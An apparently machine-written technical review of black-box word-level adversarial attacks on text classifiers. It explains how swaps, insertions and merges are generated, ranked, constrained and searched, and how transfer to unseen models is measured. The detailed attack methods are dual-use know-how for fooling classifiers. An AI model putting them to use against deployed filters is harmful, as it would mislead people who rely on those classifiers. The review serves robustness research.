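# Black-box word-level attacks on text classifiers: word swaps, word merges and transfer to unseen models

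## What a word-level attack on a text classifier is

A word-level attack on a text classifier changes a few words of a text so that the classifier mislabels it, but a human reader would still give it the original label. Text classifiers label film reviews as positive or negative, news stories by topic, and messages as spam or not spam. Researchers attack them to find their weaknesses and to learn which words they rely on.

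A classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model, correctly labels the film review "it's weird, wonderful, and not necessarily for kids" as positive. In *SEP-Attack*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced "wonderful" with "extraordinaire", and the label changed to negative. The new word sounds unnatural there, but few readers would take the sentence for a bad review. Researchers call the altered sentence an adversarial text, or adversarial example.

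A classifier computes a number, called a score, for each label it can give. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of label c is exp(z_c) divided by the sum of exp(z_k) over all labels k, where z_k is the score for label k. The classifier's answer is the label with the highest probability, and papers usually call that probability its confidence, though many also call it a score. In an example from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), a classifier labelled a film review negative with 78.0% confidence. After five word swaps, including "terrible" to "horrific" and "kids" to "youngsters", it labelled the review positive with 59.8% confidence. There were only two labels, so the probability of "negative" fell from 78.0% to 40.2%, and the label changes once that probability is below 50%.

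Attackers can also misspell words or rewrite whole sentences. *RTD-Guard* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks, gives the usual reasons for focusing on word-level attacks: spell-checkers often catch typos, and rewritten sentences succeed less often and stay less close to the original meaning. In principle, a correctly spelled synonym avoids both problems.

### The formal problem

Let x be a text of n words, y its true label and f the classifier, so that f(x) is the label that f gives to x. Researchers start only from texts that the classifier gets right, f(x) = y. The attacker then looks for a text x′ such that

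f(x′) ≠ y, subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where d measures the distance between two texts and ε is the limit on it. In this version, the untargeted one, any wrong label will do. A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong label. If there are only two labels, the two versions coincide.

The choice of d matters a good deal. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, express it as two limits. The share of changed words (the number of positions where the two texts differ, divided by n) must not exceed one threshold, and the similarity in meaning must reach another. Researchers commonly measure similarity by having a neural network turn each text into a list of numbers and taking the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Swapping "wonderful" changes one word in eight, or 12.5%. A second swap would bring the share to 25%, above the 20% cap that Alzantot and colleagues set for film reviews.

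Counting changed words by position works only if the text keeps its length. If an attack merges two adjacent words into one, every later word moves up a place. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) include merges in their attack in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*. They count a merge as one changed word if one of the pair survives and as two if neither does.

The formula does not include the human reader. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) requires that people give the altered text the same label as the original, but its program checks a similarity score during the search instead. A text can pass that check even if people would label it differently. Swapping "good" for "bad" in a long review changes a tiny share of the words but may well change the true label, in which case a classifier that changes its answer has made no mistake.

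An attacker can change an image by adding faint noise to every pixel. Huq and Pervin (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, use the same notation for text, F(x + δ) ≠ y with a small δ. But words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, and a reader can see every change. The attacker therefore has to search among combinations of word changes. If each word of a 20-word review has eight possible synonyms, there are 9²⁰ versions of the review, about 10¹⁹. Limiting the attacker to four changed words cuts this to about 20 million, still far more than anyone will submit to a classifier.

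An attacker needs only one version of the text that the classifier mislabels, so a defender has to rule out every such version. *S-GBT* (2026), a method for certifying classifiers, aims to prove that f(x′) = y for every x′ that synonym swaps can produce.

### Four levels of access

How an attacker searches depends on what the classifier returns. Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Attack*, distinguish four levels of feedback, which have several sets of names in the literature.

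| What the attacker gets from the target | Names in the literature |
|---|---|
| Its parameters and gradients | white-box, gradient-based |
| Probabilities for each text submitted | score-based, soft-label |
| Only the label for each text submitted | decision-based, hard-label |
| No answers to learn from | blind; or transfer-based, if the attacker works on a substitute model |

Gradients show how the classifier's scores would respond to small changes in each part of the input, so an attacker with full access can pick out the influential words directly. The term "black-box" covers the other three levels, even though they differ greatly. Alzantot and colleagues call their attack black-box although it uses the confidence scores from every query. The attack in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) uses only the label.

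An attacker who can see the classifier's probabilities can delete a word, see the confidence fall from, say, 78% to 71%, and conclude that the word matters. If the classifier returns only a label, nearly every small edit leaves it unchanged, and the attacker learns very little until it flips. Maheshwary and colleagues therefore swap words at random until the label changes, and then work back towards the original text.

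Zang and colleagues find that most blind attacks, at the bottom of the table, have unsatisfactory success rates, which they attribute to the attacker's complete ignorance of the target. A substitute model can reduce that ignorance without querying the target.

This is worth the trouble because queries are limited. Zang and colleagues cite one score-based attack that averaged more than 2,000 queries per adversarial text. Queries can cost money and, as Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *LBA*, sending many similar inputs raises the risk of exposure. Long texts require more queries, because the usual way to rank words by importance is to submit the text once for each word, with that word removed.

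Jin and colleagues' attack, TextFooler, works this way. On film reviews of about 215 words, it cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 90.9% to 13.6%, using an average of 1,134 queries per text. Liu and colleagues later ran TextFooler against BERT on the same dataset with a budget of 100 queries, and it succeeded on 7.1% of the texts. A budget of 100 queries is too small to rank all the words in a 215-word review, but the two experiments also differ in other respects, so the budget may not explain the whole gap.

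In a transfer attack, the attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, queries it as often as necessary, and submits only finished texts to the target. Liu and colleagues allow their own transfer attack ten submissions per text and count a success if any of them fools the target. "No queries" is therefore not strictly true, but the attacker does not use the target's answers to improve the text.

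Maheshwary and colleagues object that training substitute models takes a lot of computation, and that the plan assumes a text that fools one architecture will also fool another. The computation matters less where an attacker can train a few small models once and reuse them on many texts. The second objection is harder to answer, and only experiments can show how far the assumption holds.

### Three meanings of "ensemble"

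Papers on these attacks use the word "ensemble", or the idea behind it, in three senses.

A word-level attack can combine several kinds of edit. CLARE, an attack by Li and colleagues, can replace a word, insert one or merge two, at any position in the text. Experiments with such attacks test whether a wider choice of edits fools the target classifier more often or with fewer changes.

A word-level attack can also be a cascade, in which several attack methods run in turn, each on the texts where the previous one failed. Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, call their combination of methods "a special case of ensemble learning". A cascade helps to the extent that different methods fail on different texts.

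An ensemble can also consist of models. In a substitute ensemble, the attacker combines the scores of several substitute models and attacks them as if they were one classifier. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) does this by averaging the models' scores. The question is whether the resulting text also fools a classifier outside the ensemble.

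A good result in one sense is not evidence of a good result in the others. CLARE and the usual cascades query the target throughout, so a high success rate shows only that they can fool a classifier they have queried. Chen and colleagues choose a sequence of three attack methods using one local model and one dataset, then reuse that sequence against other classifiers on other datasets. Only the choice and order of the methods carry over, because each method still queries the new target and produces new texts for it.

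### Datasets and classifiers

Four English datasets appear in most of the experiments. MR, Yelp and IMDB contain reviews labelled positive or negative. AG News has four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The text lengths below come from Jin and colleagues and are listed with what TextFooler needed to attack BERT on each dataset.

| Dataset | Labels | Average length (words) | Words changed | Queries per text |
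|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 2 | 20 | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG News | 4 | 43 | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp | 2 | 152 | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB | 2 | 215 | 6.1% | 1,134 |

Long texts require more queries, but they also give the attacker more words to change. TextFooler changed 6.1% of the words on IMDB, or about 13 words in a 215-word text, and 16.7% on MR, or about three words in a 20-word text. A limit set as a fixed share of the words therefore allows more changes in a long review.

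Two success rates on Yelp or IMDB may also come from rather different texts, because researchers can restrict the length of the texts they test. Li and colleagues tested only texts of up to 100 words, although Yelp reviews average 130 by their count, and Alzantot and colleagues limited IMDB reviews to 100 words.

The effect of the number of labels is less clear. With two labels, the classifier stops predicting the true one when its probability drops below 50%. With four, it may stop at 45%, if one other label has all the rest, or still predict the true label at 30%, if the other three share the remainder equally. TextFooler had to change the largest share of words on AG News, but AG News is also the only one of the four datasets about topics rather than opinions, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the number of labels from that of the subject matter.

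The classifiers come from a few families. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides a window of a few words along the text and detects phrases that are typical of a class. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads the text in order and keeps a running summary. BERT is a masked language model, which is first trained on a very large body of text to fill in hidden words from the words around them. Researchers then train it further on a classification task. ALBERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT are close relatives of BERT. Recent papers also attack large language models, though usually ones well behind the best of 2026. Guo and colleagues, for instance, test models up to GPT-4o.

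These models also differ in tokenisation, which is how a model splits a text into units before processing it. Many of the CNNs and LSTMs take whole words and typically treat a word outside their vocabulary as unknown. BERT takes word pieces, so it can break a rare word into more familiar fragments. Character-based models take single letters. After the swap to "extraordinaire", one classifier might receive an unknown word, another a few fragments and another fourteen letters. Yuan and colleagues studied 63 classifiers and found that differences in tokenisation affected transfer more than differences in architecture did.

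### History

The field is about ten years old. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) adapted earlier attacks, mostly on images, to the family of networks that includes the LSTM. Huq and Pervin note that the replacement words were random, so the sentences lost their meaning. In 2018, Alzantot and colleagues built a synonym attack that took meaning and grammar into account, needed only the classifier's scores, and succeeded on 97% of the film reviews they tried. TextFooler followed in 2019, with BERT among its targets. In 2020 several groups, including Li and colleagues, used masked language models to propose the new words, while Zang and colleagues and Maheshwary and colleagues built word-level attacks that need only labels. That year Yuan and colleagues also made what they describe as the first systematic study of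 transfer between text classifiers, and the *TextAttack* (2020) toolkit gathered many of the existing attacks into one software package. Much of the work since then has tried to use fewer queries. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, cut the number of queries by up to about a quarter, and *PivotAttack* (2026), LBA and OASIS all work with labels alone under a fixed query limit. Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025), in *destroR*, attack classifiers of Bangla text, and *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses large language models to write adversarial texts that transfer to other models. Transfer between text classifiers has been studied less than query-based attacks, and Liu and colleagues still called it "under-explored" in 2026.

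## How word swaps, insertions and merges are generated

Attacks with access to the classifier's probabilities mostly follow one procedure. The attacker ranks the words by how much the classifier depends on them, proposes replacements for the important ones, rejects those that would spoil the meaning or grammar, and submits the rest to the classifier. The attack stops when the label changes or no candidates remain. Attacks that insert or merge words follow much the same steps, but have more edits to choose from at each position.

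Suppose a two-label classifier gives the invented film review "This clever little film kept me smiling" a 0.94 probability of being "positive".

### Ranking the words

TextFooler ranks words by deleting them one at a time. If p(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the true label y for the text x, the importance of word i is

I(i) = p(y | x) − p(y | x without word i).

If deleting "clever" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.94 to 0.70, the importance of "clever" is 0.24. When a deletion changes the label, Jin and colleagues also add the rise in the probability of the new label. If deleting a word lowered "positive" from 0.94 to 0.45, "negative" would rise by the same 0.49, giving the word an importance of 0.98 and putting it at the top of the list. TextFooler then removes function words such as "the" and "when" from the list, because replacing them tends to break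 the grammar.

*Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search*, by Yang, Liu and colleagues, describes two ways to take a word out besides deleting it. BERT-Attack, one of the 2020 attacks that use a masked language model, replaces the word with a mask. An older measure called word saliency replaces it with a marker for an unknown word.

All three measures show how much the classifier depends on a word, but not whether any replacement will weaken its prediction. "Smiling" may be the most important word in the example, but if its only synonym is "grinning" and the classifier treats the two alike, swapping them gains the attack nothing. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS, an attack that deals with this by multiplying a word's saliency by the fall in probability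 that its best synonym causes. PWWS therefore has to try the synonyms of every word before it makes its first change.

Belde and colleagues try to rank words without using a query for each one. They start from BinarySelect, an earlier method that removes half of the text at a time and continues searching in the half that mattered more. It can miss an influential word in the other half, and it must repeat the search for each additional word. On IMDB reviews, against a DistilBERT classifier, BinarySelect averaged 484 queries per successful attack, compared with 425 for word-by-word ranking.

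Hybrid Select divides the text into a few parts, then divides the most influential part again, and so on. Once a part is no longer than a tenth of the text, it tests that part's words by deleting them one by one. With three parts at each step, a 200-word review shrinks to about 67, then 22, then 7 words in nine queries, and testing the last seven words takes seven more. Finding the first word to attack therefore takes 16 queries instead of 200.

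The saving over a whole attack is much smaller because the attack repeats the search for each further word and also uses queries to try out synonyms. The variant that first divides the text into sentences needed 362 queries in the same test, a quarter fewer than BinarySelect but only 15% fewer than word-by-word ranking. It also changed 9% of the words, compared with 7% for word-by-word ranking, presumably because it sometimes picks a less influential word. The gain was larger against GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, where queries fell from 593 to 428 and the success rate rose from 90% to 98%.

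### Where replacement words come from

PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups words into sets of synonyms. Every replacement is a synonym of the original word in at least one sense, but that may not be the sense used in the text. Yang and colleagues print a news story in which PWWS changed the headline "Afghan women make brief Olympic debut" to "Afghan women arrive brief Olympic introduction", and a judo player's "first match" to a "first peer". "Match" and "peer" are synonyms when both mean an equal, but here "match" means a contest. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, also point out that WordNet has few synonyms for most words and none for many others, such as proper nouns.

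Word vectors give longer lists of candidate replacements. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program computes from the contexts in which a word appears, so words from similar contexts get similar vectors. Antonyms also appear in similar contexts. In GloVe, a popular set of vectors, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" are "pricey", "cheaper" and "costly". Counter-fitting corrects this by using lists of known synonyms and antonyms to move the vectors of synonyms closer together and those of antonyms further apart. TextFooler takes up to 50 candidates from counter-fitted vectors, each with a cosine similarity to the original word above 0.7.

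Counter-fitting removes many antonyms from a word's list of substitutes, but the list is still the same in every sentence. The list for "poor" may therefore include "broke" even when "poor" describes a restaurant's service (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020, *BAE*). In a technology story that Li and colleagues quote, TextFooler changed "to deliver live television" to "to doing viva television". In another story, it could not replace "cybersecurity" because its vectors do not include that word.

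Zang and colleagues choose replacement words using sememes, which linguists define as the smallest units of meaning. The HowNet database describes each sense of over 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 sememes. One word may replace another if a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. The attack swaps only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, keeps the part of speech, and puts the new word into the right grammatical form.

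HowNet covers many words that WordNet does not. When Yang and colleagues added HowNet to a WordNet-based search on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions on ten topics, success against a CNN rose from 70.3% to 90.1%, with fewer words changed. Zang and colleagues argue that sememes also avoid the antonyms and merely related words that vectors let in, but this seems overstated, at least for looser versions of the method. Yang and colleagues accept a word that shares just one sememe with the original, and their combined pool turned "How do I become a baseball player?" into a question about becoming a "cubicle player".

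A masked language model uses the rest of the sentence to predict replacements for a word. BAE hides the word, uses BERT to fill the gap, and takes the 50 likeliest words as candidates. BERT-Attack also takes its candidates from BERT. The candidates usually fit the grammar and context, and they need not be in any thesaurus. But the hidden word isn't part of the model's input, so the predictions may differ from it in meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan note that BERT may well predict "bad" in place of "good" in "the food was good". In "This clever little film kept me smiling", it could replace "clever" with "stupid" as readily as with "smart".

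*A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) describes an attack that gives BERT the original sentence followed by the masked one, so the input still contains the hidden word when BERT predicts replacements. The attack then discards suggestions whose counter-fitted vectors are too far from the original word's. It changed "a portrait of grace in this world" in one review to "a sketch of beauty in this world", while TextFooler produced "a spitting of grace in this universe". Against BERT on IMDB, it reduced accuracy to 9.5% and changed 4.2% of the words, compared with 13.6% and 6.1% for TextFooler. The two attacks performed almost equally well on the short MR reviews. Maheshwary and colleagues admit that some of their candidates are still not synonyms.

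Word swaps from masked models also work less well against some targets. Against an LSTM on MR, BAE's swaps reduced accuracy to 24.2% and TextFooler reduced it to 25.5%. Against a BERT classifier, BAE's swaps reduced accuracy to 44.1% and TextFooler reduced it to 30.7%. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that BAE's words disturb the BERT classifier less because the classifier and the model proposing the words both started as the same BERT. Li and colleagues make a similar guess about their own attack, which did slightly better against BERT with words from RoBERTa.

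The attacks in these comparisons differ in more than the source of their words. *Fraud's Bargain Attack* (Ni, Sun and Liu, 2023) changed only the source within its own attack, using AG News and a small neural classifier as the target. Perplexity, in the last column, measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, so lower numbers mean more fluent text.

| Source of candidates | Success rate | Similarity to original | Perplexity |
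|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 55.1% | 0.72 | 260 |
| Nearest word vectors | 72.9% | 0.77 | 201 |
| Masked language model | 81.1% | 0.70 | 178 |
| Masked model and vectors together | 93.1% | 0.82 | 133 |

The masked model alone fools the classifier more often than WordNet or vectors alone, but it has the lowest similarity, as one would expect if it sometimes proposes words with a different meaning. Combining it with vectors improves all three measures. These vectors come from BERT and are not counter-fitted, so the result may not hold exactly for TextFooler's vectors.

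### Constraints

Attacks check candidates in several ways before accepting them. The check that takes the least computation requires the new word to have the same part of speech as the old one. This keeps most sentences grammatical but doesn't rule out antonyms, since "good" and "bad" are both adjectives. TextAttack's version of PWWS also forbids changing function words or changing the same word twice. Without the second rule, an attack could change "clever" to "crafty" and then to "sly", moving away from the original meaning even though each word is a fair synonym of the one before.

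The sentence-similarity score is the main check against antonyms. TextFooler and BAE compute it from the vectors of a network called the Universal Sentence Encoder, and BAE rejects any edit that scores below 0.8. In a 215-word review, changing one word hardly changes the vector of the whole text. Li and colleagues therefore compare only a 15-word window around the edit, both for their own attack and for the attacks they test alongside it.

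The similarity score is still only a rough guide to meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan found that insertions score highest of all their edits, which they attribute to insertions keeping every original word in its original order. But one inserted word can change the meaning considerably. In an example from Li and colleagues, a restaurant review full of praise says the broth "doesn't just taste like hot water". Inserting "bland" changes this to "doesn't just taste bland like hot water", which suggests that the broth is bland and watery.

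Stricter constraints make the text more fluent but reduce the attack's success rate. Li and colleagues added a language model to TextFooler to reject words that do not fit their context. On Yelp reviews, perplexity fell from 163 to 90 and the success rate fell from 77% to 34%. Success rates are therefore hard to compare unless the attacks had to satisfy the same constraints.

### Searching for a combination

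One swap is often not enough, so the attack has to find a set of swaps that together change the label. TextFooler does this greedily. It starts with the most important word and submits every candidate that passes the filters. If any change the label, it picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the true label's probability most and moves on to the next most important word, without revisiting earlier ones.

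This is quick, but the order is fixed in advance. Yang and colleagues give an example in which changing the first three words on the list fails, although changing only the first and third would have worked. Their own search tests the remaining words again before choosing the next one. It first finds the best replacement for every word and tries each one alone. If none of them changes the label, it keeps the most damaging one, tries it with each of the others, keeps the best pair, and so on. Limited to single-word WordNet synonyms and 20 changed words, this search succeeded on 95.6% of IMDB reviews against a CNN and changed 4.5 words on average. PWWS succeeded on 90.6% and changed 5.9.

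Beam search works like greedy search but keeps several versions of the text at each step, say three, and tries the next change on all of them. A version that ranked second after one swap can then turn out best after two. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of versions kept. If only one version is kept, beam search is the same as greedy search.

The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues keeps a population of altered texts. In each round it scores them all and is more likely to choose those closest to the wrong label as parents. It builds each new text by taking every word at random from one of two parents, which can combine useful swaps from two partly successful texts. It then makes one more swap in each new text.

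Zang and colleagues use particle swarm optimisation, a search method modelled on flocks of birds. Each "particle" is one version of the text and starts with a single random swap. The algorithm records the best version each particle has reached and the best version reached by any particle in the swarm. In each round, a particle copies some words from these two versions. Each word position has a number, called its velocity, that sets the chance of copying the word there. Particles copy mostly from their own best version in early rounds and from the swarm's best version later. After each round, a particle may also receive a random swap, but the chance of this falls as more of its words change and reaches zero once half of them have.

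With sememe candidates, the particle swarm attack reached a 100% success rate against an LSTM on IMDB, but it needs a lot of computation. Zang and colleagues use a population of 60 and 20 rounds for both their particle swarm search and the genetic search, so each search scores about 1,200 texts if no round succeeds. In Yang and colleagues' tests on AG News, the particle swarm took 6.5 hours to attack a CNN with 1,000 texts, while TextFooler took about eight minutes in the same software.

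### CLARE: replace, insert and merge

CLARE, Li and colleagues' attack, applies the masked-model idea to three kinds of edit. For a text x₁ … xₙ and a position i, it prepares three masked texts, with ___ for the mask:

- Replace: x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ ___ xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ
- Insert: x₁ … xᵢ ___ xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ
- Merge: x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ ___ xᵢ₊₂ … xₙ

Replace hides one word, Insert opens a gap after it, and Merge hides two neighbouring words behind a single mask. The text therefore keeps its length, grows by one word or shrinks by one. All three then continue in the same way. A masked language model, usually a small version of RoBERTa, proposes words for the gap, and CLARE keeps the set

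Z = { z : p_MLM(z | masked text) > k and sim(x, x_z) > l }.

Here p_MLM is the masked model's probability for the word z, x_z is the text with z in the gap, and sim is the similarity score. The threshold k keeps the text fluent and l keeps it close to the original. Raising either one makes the attack fail more often. From Z, CLARE picks the word that leaves the true label with the lowest probability:

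z* = the z in Z that minimises p(y | x_z).

If Z is empty, the attack drops that edit. This leaves up to three finished edits at each position, or up to 3n in all. CLARE keeps only the most damaging one at each position to prevent repeated changes in one place, such as merging "New York" into "Seattle" and then replacing "Seattle" with "Boston". The attack then applies the remaining edits one at a time, most damaging first, until the label changes or it reaches its edit limit.

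CLARE chooses a position only after it knows which word would go there. BAE and BERT-Attack rank the positions before looking for words, so they can first change important words that have no useful replacements. BAE has four modes. It can only replace words, only insert them, do either one at each important word, or replace a word and insert another next to it. Li and colleagues also say that BAE inserts words only next to a word it has replaced, but this is true only of the last mode.

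CLARE merges two words only if they form a noun phrase, because this gives more grammatical results. The most common pairs it merged in AG News texts were an adjective with a noun (31% of merges), two nouns (22%), and a noun with a word such as "the" (12%). In the Sprint story that TextFooler garbled, CLARE changed "a network the chipmaker is building" to "a network Qualcomm is building". The story had already named Qualcomm as the chipmaker, so the merge keeps the meaning. TextAttack's documentation gives a clumsier example, in which "I like the movie" becomes "I like film".

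A merge can also delete a word. In a story about the government's "cybersecurity chief", the masked model's first suggestion for the pair was "chief". Li and colleagues count this as one changed word, but they would count "administrator", a later suggestion, as two. Counting every merge as one change would make attacks with merges seem to change less text than attacks with swaps.

Trying so many edits takes a very large number of queries. Belde and colleagues ran CLARE against DistilBERT on IMDB, where it averaged 29,460 queries per successful attack, compared with 1,498 for PWWS and 362 for their own sentence-level method. Trying 50 candidates for each of three masks at 215 positions would take about 32,000 queries, which is close to CLARE's average. But CLARE changed only 1% of the words, compared with 5% for PWWS and 9% for the sentence-level method.

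### A worked example

This example uses the film review again, with k = 0.005 and l = 0.70. All the numbers are invented. At the third word, "little", CLARE can replace the word, insert another after it, or merge "little film" into one word. The table shows a few words the masked model might generate.

| Edit | Proposed word | Masked model's probability | Similarity | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
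| Replace "little" | short | 0.070 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Replace "little" | indie | 0.020 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Insert after "little" | family | 0.040 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Insert after "little" | horror | 0.030 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Merge "little film" | comedy | 0.050 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Merge "little film" | trick | 0.030 | 0.61 | rejected |
| Merge "little film" | flick | 0.002 | 0.92 | rejected |

CLARE does not submit "trick" or "flick" to the classifier. "Trick" fails the similarity test, and the masked model gives "flick" too low a probability, although it would have been a good choice. The probability of "positive" is 0.86 after the best replacement ("indie"), 0.80 after the best insertion ("horror") and 0.77 after the best merge ("comedy"). CLARE keeps the merge for this position because it gives the lowest probability, and discards the other two edits.

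A merge is not possible at the second word, "clever", because "clever little" is not a noun phrase. Suppose the best edit there is to replace "clever" with "silly", which lowers the probability to 0.62, and that no edit elsewhere lowers it below 0.80.

CLARE first applies the most damaging edit, which introduces "silly". The classifier still labels "This silly little film kept me smiling" positive, with a score of 0.62. CLARE then merges "little film" into "comedy", giving "This silly comedy kept me smiling". If the score for "positive" falls to 0.46, the label changes and the attack stops. Most readers would still call the review positive.

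CLARE measured each edit on the original text, so it had no measure of their combined effect. Here they reinforced each other enough for the attack to succeed. With other numbers, the second edit might have had little effect once "clever" was gone, and CLARE would have continued down its list without reordering it. The two edits count as three changed words, one for "silly" and two for the merge, which is 43% of a seven-word review and would exceed any of the usual limits.

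### Bigram swaps and random edits

Yang and colleagues adopted two-word edits for a different reason. Swapping single words breaks up fixed phrases, so "high school" can become "tall school" and "New York" can become "Fresh York". Their attack, BU-MHS, first looks up each pair of neighbouring words (a bigram) in WordNet. If the pair has synonyms as a unit, the attack uses those and otherwise leaves the two words alone. "High school" becomes "secondary school", which keeps the length. "Olympic Games" becomes "Olympiad" and "baseball player" becomes "ballplayer", which are effectively merges because one word replaces two.

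Such merges tend to preserve meaning better than CLARE's because they come from a dictionary, but there are fewer of them because most pairs of words have no entry. For single words, BU-MHS uses both WordNet and HowNet. It can also replace a name with another of the same type, such as one person's name with another's, choosing a name that is frequent in texts with other labels. Replacing a person's name changes who the text is about, though a reader may still give it the same label.

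Bigrams make the altered text more natural, which Yang and colleagues illustrate with examples. Against a CNN on AG News, the attack succeeded on 91.8% of texts when it used bigrams and 92.8% when it did not. A slight loss is not surprising, since giving priority to word pairs rules out some single-word swaps.

In each round, Fraud's Bargain Attack, from Ni and colleagues, first picks a type of edit at random, choosing substitution with probability 0.6 and insertion or removal with probability 0.2 each. It then picks a position at random, and any word can be chosen, though important words are more likely to be. For a substitution, it draws the new word from a mixture of masked-model suggestions and nearest word vectors, and for an insertion, from the masked model alone. Removal is less restricted than CLARE's merges, which can delete a word only from a noun phrase. It could remove the "not"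 from "not funny".

Whether the attack keeps an edit depends on a rule from statistics, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Each version x′ of the text gets a value π(x′) proportional to

R(x′) + λ · sim(x′, x),

where R(x′) is one minus the true label's probability and λ sets the weight of similarity. With K labels, R stops growing once the true label's probability is down to 1/K. Beyond that point only greater similarity can raise the value, so the attack has no reason to keep damaging a text that already fools the classifier. The probability of accepting a move from the current version x_t to x′ is

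α = min(1, [π(x′) / π(x_t)] × [q(x_t | x′) / q(x′ | x_t)]),

where q is the probability that the random process proposes that move. If the moves there and back are equally likely, the attack always accepts an edit that raises the value. An edit that lowers it from 1.2 to 0.9 has a 75% chance. A bad edit can therefore get in, but later rounds can undo it, which TextFooler and CLARE cannot do. At the end, the attack takes the version with the fewest changes among those that fool the classifier.

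Ni and colleagues also ran the random edits without the acceptance rule. Success on AG News fell from 93.1% to 25.2% against the small classifier and from 81.9% to 21.4% against a relative of BERT. They counted a text as a success only if at most a quarter of its words had changed and its similarity was at least 0.5. Without the acceptance rule, random edits may easily break those limits, so part of the drop may come from texts that fooled the classifier but had changed too much.

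## How transfer to an unseen classifier is measured

The success rate of an attack that queries its target throughout is easy to interpret because only one classifier is involved. A transfer experiment involves two, and either may mislabel a text before the attack alters it. Researchers differ in how they treat these texts, so the same experiment can yield different success rates.

### Success rate and transfer rate

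The attack success rate against a classifier is

(correctly labelled texts that the attack turns into errors) / (all correctly labelled texts).

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives the most popular form of the transfer rate. If P altered texts fool the substitute and Q of them also fool the target, the rate is Q/P.

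Suppose an attacker has 1,000 film reviews (the numbers are invented). The substitute and the target each label 900 correctly, and both are right on 840. The attack makes the substitute mislabel 600 of the 900 reviews it had labelled correctly, a success rate of 66.7%. The attacker submits those 600 altered reviews to the target, which mislabels 240 of them. The target had already mislabelled the original versions of 30 of those 240, so the attack caused only 210 new errors.

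| Errors counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 210 new errors | all 1,000 reviews | 21.0% |
| 210 new errors | the 900 reviews the target got right | 23.3% |
| 210 new errors | the 840 reviews both models got right | 25.0% |
| 210 new errors | the 560 reviews that fooled the substitute and that the target had got right | 37.5% |
| all 240 errors | the 600 reviews that fooled the substitute | 40.0% |

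The highest rate is nearly twice the lowest, and all five are in some sense correct. Liu and colleagues divide by the texts the target got right. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021), a paper on image classifiers, divides by the examples both models got right. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, uses the definition in the fourth row. Yuan and colleagues count every altered text that the target mislabels, as in the last row, and so do He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*

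The last two rows are close because the invented target is accurate. A target that mislabels a quarter of the original texts could have a transfer rate of about 25% even if the alterations had no effect on it.

An attack can have a high transfer rate and still cause few errors. Suppose a second, weaker attack fools the substitute on only 100 reviews, 60 of which also fool the target. Its transfer rate is 60%, compared with 40% for the first attack, but it causes 60 errors in the target instead of 240. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny prefers the conditional rate because the share of all texts that fool both models also depends on how accurate the models are and how strong the attack is. That is a good reason if the aim is to learn whether two models have the same weaknesses, but the success rate in the second row is more useful for learning how exposed the target is.

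*Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2024) measures transfer as the fall in the target's accuracy from the original texts to the altered ones. In the invented experiment, the target labels 560 of the 600 originals correctly (93.3%) and 360 of the altered reviews (60.0%), so accuracy falls by 33.3 percentage points. This is less than the 37.5% in the table, partly because the alterations corrected the target's answer on ten reviews, which offsets ten of the new errors.

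All these measures record only whether the target's answer is right. Gu and colleagues also describe a measure of how far the true label drops in the target's ranking of the labels. With two labels it adds nothing, since the true label can only be first or second. On AG News, which has four topics, it would distinguish a story whose true topic drops to second from one whose true topic drops to last.

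Small differences between rates may also be due to chance. Yuan and colleagues tested 500 altered texts from each substitute. If the true rate were 40%, the measured rate would usually fall within about four percentage points of that. The Arabic experiment used 245 texts from each dataset, which widens the margin to about six points.

### The base transfer rate

Some classifiers are easier to fool than others, whichever substitute the attacker uses. A high transfer rate may therefore mean that the substitute resembles the target, or only that the target is easy to fool. To distinguish these explanations, Yuan and colleagues measure a base transfer rate for each target. They train the same model twice, with the same settings but different random starting values, then attack one copy and test the altered texts on the other. The second copy is about as similar to the first as a separately trained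 model can be. They subtract this base rate from the rate they get with a different substitute.

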